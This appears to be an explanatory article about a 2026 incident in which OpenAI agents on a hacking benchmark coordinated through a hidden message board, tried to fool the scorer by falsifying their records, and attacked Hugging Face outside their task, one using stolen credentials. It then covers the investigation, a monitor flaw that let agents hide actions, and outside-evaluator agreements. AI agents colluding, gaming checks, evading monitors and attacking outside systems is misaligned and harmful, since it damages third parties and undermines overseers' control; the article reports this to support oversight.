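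### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to the most detailed outside investigation of an AI developer made public so far. The attack began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not let anyone in, which the benchmark's designers had not noticed.

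Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what happened next. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. All of them could install software from a shared internal store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of 8 July, one agent began leaving messages in the store by creating folders with the messages as their names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

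Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of agents tried to fool the scorer, for example by swapping the target for an easier one or falsifying the record of their actions. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. On 11 July this work turned into an attack on Hugging Face that about 700 agents joined. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

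The investigators understand that OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had generated. This makes it harder to dismiss their attack on another company as a product of unusual pressure.

### Six days on site

On 28 July METR called on companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI agreed to an investigation the next day. It brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

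The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were. The investigators therefore could not say whether OpenAI had made another attack less likely.

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts that its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and on the last visit added a broader set of almost 1,200 transcripts. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the message board, was a stage of a joint project. They learned from the added transcripts that it was an agent's name.

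The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems or run experiments on the unreleased model, which OpenAI had encrypted and withdrawn from its own researchers too.

To check whether the evidence was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had successfully disguised, all in small experiments. The investigators could not rule out that an agent had altered a record without leaving a trace.

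### Using a model to investigate itself

Nobody could have read all the evidence, because many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) long. If they averaged five million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read one transcript and more than 160 working years to read them all.

The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained some serious mistakes. The agents missed a large amount of data for a chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also failed to make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive when it used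 stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description.

Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but acknowledged that they often had to defer to the agents and had probably missed other errors. They saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed. The basic facts are fairly reliable, because anyone can count messages on a board. The explanation of why agents acted as they did is less certain, because it depends on which passages the model selected and how it summarised them.

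Under the terms of publication, OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators could say whether a redaction had removed something important, and reported that none had, except where the text notes it. Even an unpaid evaluator can depend on a company's goodwill, because the company decides whether to invite outsiders again. METR took no fee, but the investigators disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some of their decisions on drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

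OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

In a second review that summer, between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents, under escort and on devices that stayed in the building. They found a way for an agent to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards in use, but they did not verify this. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public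 received a summary. This time the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes most of the terms.

| Organisation | Work | Notable limits |
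|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models work against their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | OpenAI selects the interviewees and can redact supporting evidence |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results | Covers one training run; the two sides were still discussing a second assessment, of monitoring |
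| Transluce | Spends six weeks on whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027 | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than oversight, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. METR has more freedom than the others to decide what to look for, but only within the chosen training run.

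Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows most clearly how the limits work. Apollo can see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but it has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because much of what would embarrass an AI developer is also a security matter, such as a report that agents could switch off their monitoring.

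OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). If any other employee approaches them, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was broken for a week in October, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it from other evidence. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it weakened the conclusions.

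This right to describe the limits is the best part of the agreement. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess, and it can explain how redactions affect its findings. Kosovo's advisory panel was similarly free to complain about UNMIK. Its complaints embarrassed the mission but did not get the panel the missing documents.

### Altman's pledge and METR's proposal

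The agreements fall well short of what Sam Altman promised. On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, he said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a proposal METR published in October, which asked for access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include training code and the company's simulation tools. Specifying the type of employee matters because employees have different levels of access. METR also wanted a broad survey of how a developer's agents might misbehave, including incidents inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

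Critics mainly object to how much control OpenAI has. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose whom the team interviews, so it could reject someone who had criticised it. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the agreements support the magazine's description of the interviews.) Von Arx notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might show that engineers had worried about a problem months before the company acknowledged it. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

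Some of the strongest criticism comes from the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised much more. The researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also saw the negotiations from inside. thezvi reports that they were dismissed over how they had shared information in an outside collaboration on safety, so remaining employees may be careful about what they tell Apollo, even with permission.

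OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those commitments cover much less than Altman called for, so OpenAI could meet them without fulfilling his own commitment.

### The case for limits

CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators will take their methods to competitors. The worry is reasonable because a few organisations do most of the evaluations, and they examine several rival developers.

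Security is another concern, because each additional person with access to an unreleased model is another potential target for thieves or foreign spies. Outside testing has also gone wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external partners had identified incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended limits of a cyber test. The partners deserve credit for finding these incidents, but a company could reasonably insist that dangerous tests take place on its own premises.

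OpenAI also says that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Starting small has some value, since a leak in the first months could lead every developer to stop admitting outside assessors.

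These arguments justify some restrictions better than others. Keeping laptops on site and barring evaluators from working for a rival for a year both protect secrets. Letting the company choose the interviewees protects few more, because a confidentiality agreement would cover whatever any employee said. It mainly protects the company from being contradicted by its own staff. OpenAI could give up that control without sharing any more code.

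The pilot argument will also weaken with time. The first phase will look like a real beginning if Transluce's second assessment goes ahead in early 2027 with the access OpenAI describes, including information on how test results affect release decisions. If the scope stays the same, Korbak's reading will be hard to dispute.

Anthropic made its pledge first, but according to TecnoAndroid, OpenAI appeared in mid-November to be the first developer to act on such a pledge. OpenAI therefore deserves credit for agreements that outsiders can criticise in detail. The White House Accord does not commit its other signatories to letting outsiders work inside their companies.

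### Government evaluators

Government evaluators also mostly depend on the companies' consent. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both work with developers under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes, and neither can compel a company to hand over a model.

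Even so, outside evaluators have had useful access. By September 2025 OpenAI had given the British institute versions of its models without the usual refusals, so testers could look for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Voluntary cooperation produces this kind of result most easily, because the company wants to know about the flaw as much as the government does.

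Government evaluators have some advantages over private ones. They can use classified knowledge of weapons to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, and they do not need developers as clients. But a ministry that wants AI companies to invest in its country has the same conflict of interest as California. And a government with no right to access a model has to accept whatever testing time the developer gives it, as the British institute did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

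The European Commission is the main exception, because it can order an evaluation without the developer's consent. But it has weaker authority over models still in development, where embedded evaluators would be most useful.

### Can the methods keep pace?

Evaluators' tests go out of date as models change. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations tested a model like a chatbot, with questions such as a user would ask. An agent that works for days with its own tools may pass such a test and still do something dangerous well into a task.

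Even apparently simple scores have become hard to interpret. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol measured how long a software task the model could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Two honest evaluators could therefore publish very different numbers for the same model. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 62.5 percent if the evaluator discards those 20 tasks.

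Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every report state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Like Gomez and colleagues, they want extra reviews after a serious incident, but they would leave the fastest changes to automated monitoring. This is sensible, but the monitoring would itself need checking and would probably rely on AI.

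The Hugging Face investigation already had this problem. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt admitted afterwards that there were no good approaches for overseeing many AI agents working together. More capable models will produce more evidence and may hide their actions better, but they may also get better at analyzing that evidence. No one knows which effect will be stronger, and an investigator can't find out by asking the model.

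Investigators could test the AI agents they use to analyze transcripts by inserting, say, 50 known examples of deception and counting how many the agents find. If the agents found 40, investigators could estimate that they miss about a fifth of deception similar to the planted examples. Investigators could also have another company's model repeat part of the analysis, since unrelated models are less likely to miss the same things.

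Developers could help by keeping better records. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack did not show when each action took place. OpenAI retrieved exact timestamps for 20 actions but said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct the rest, so the investigators had to estimate them.
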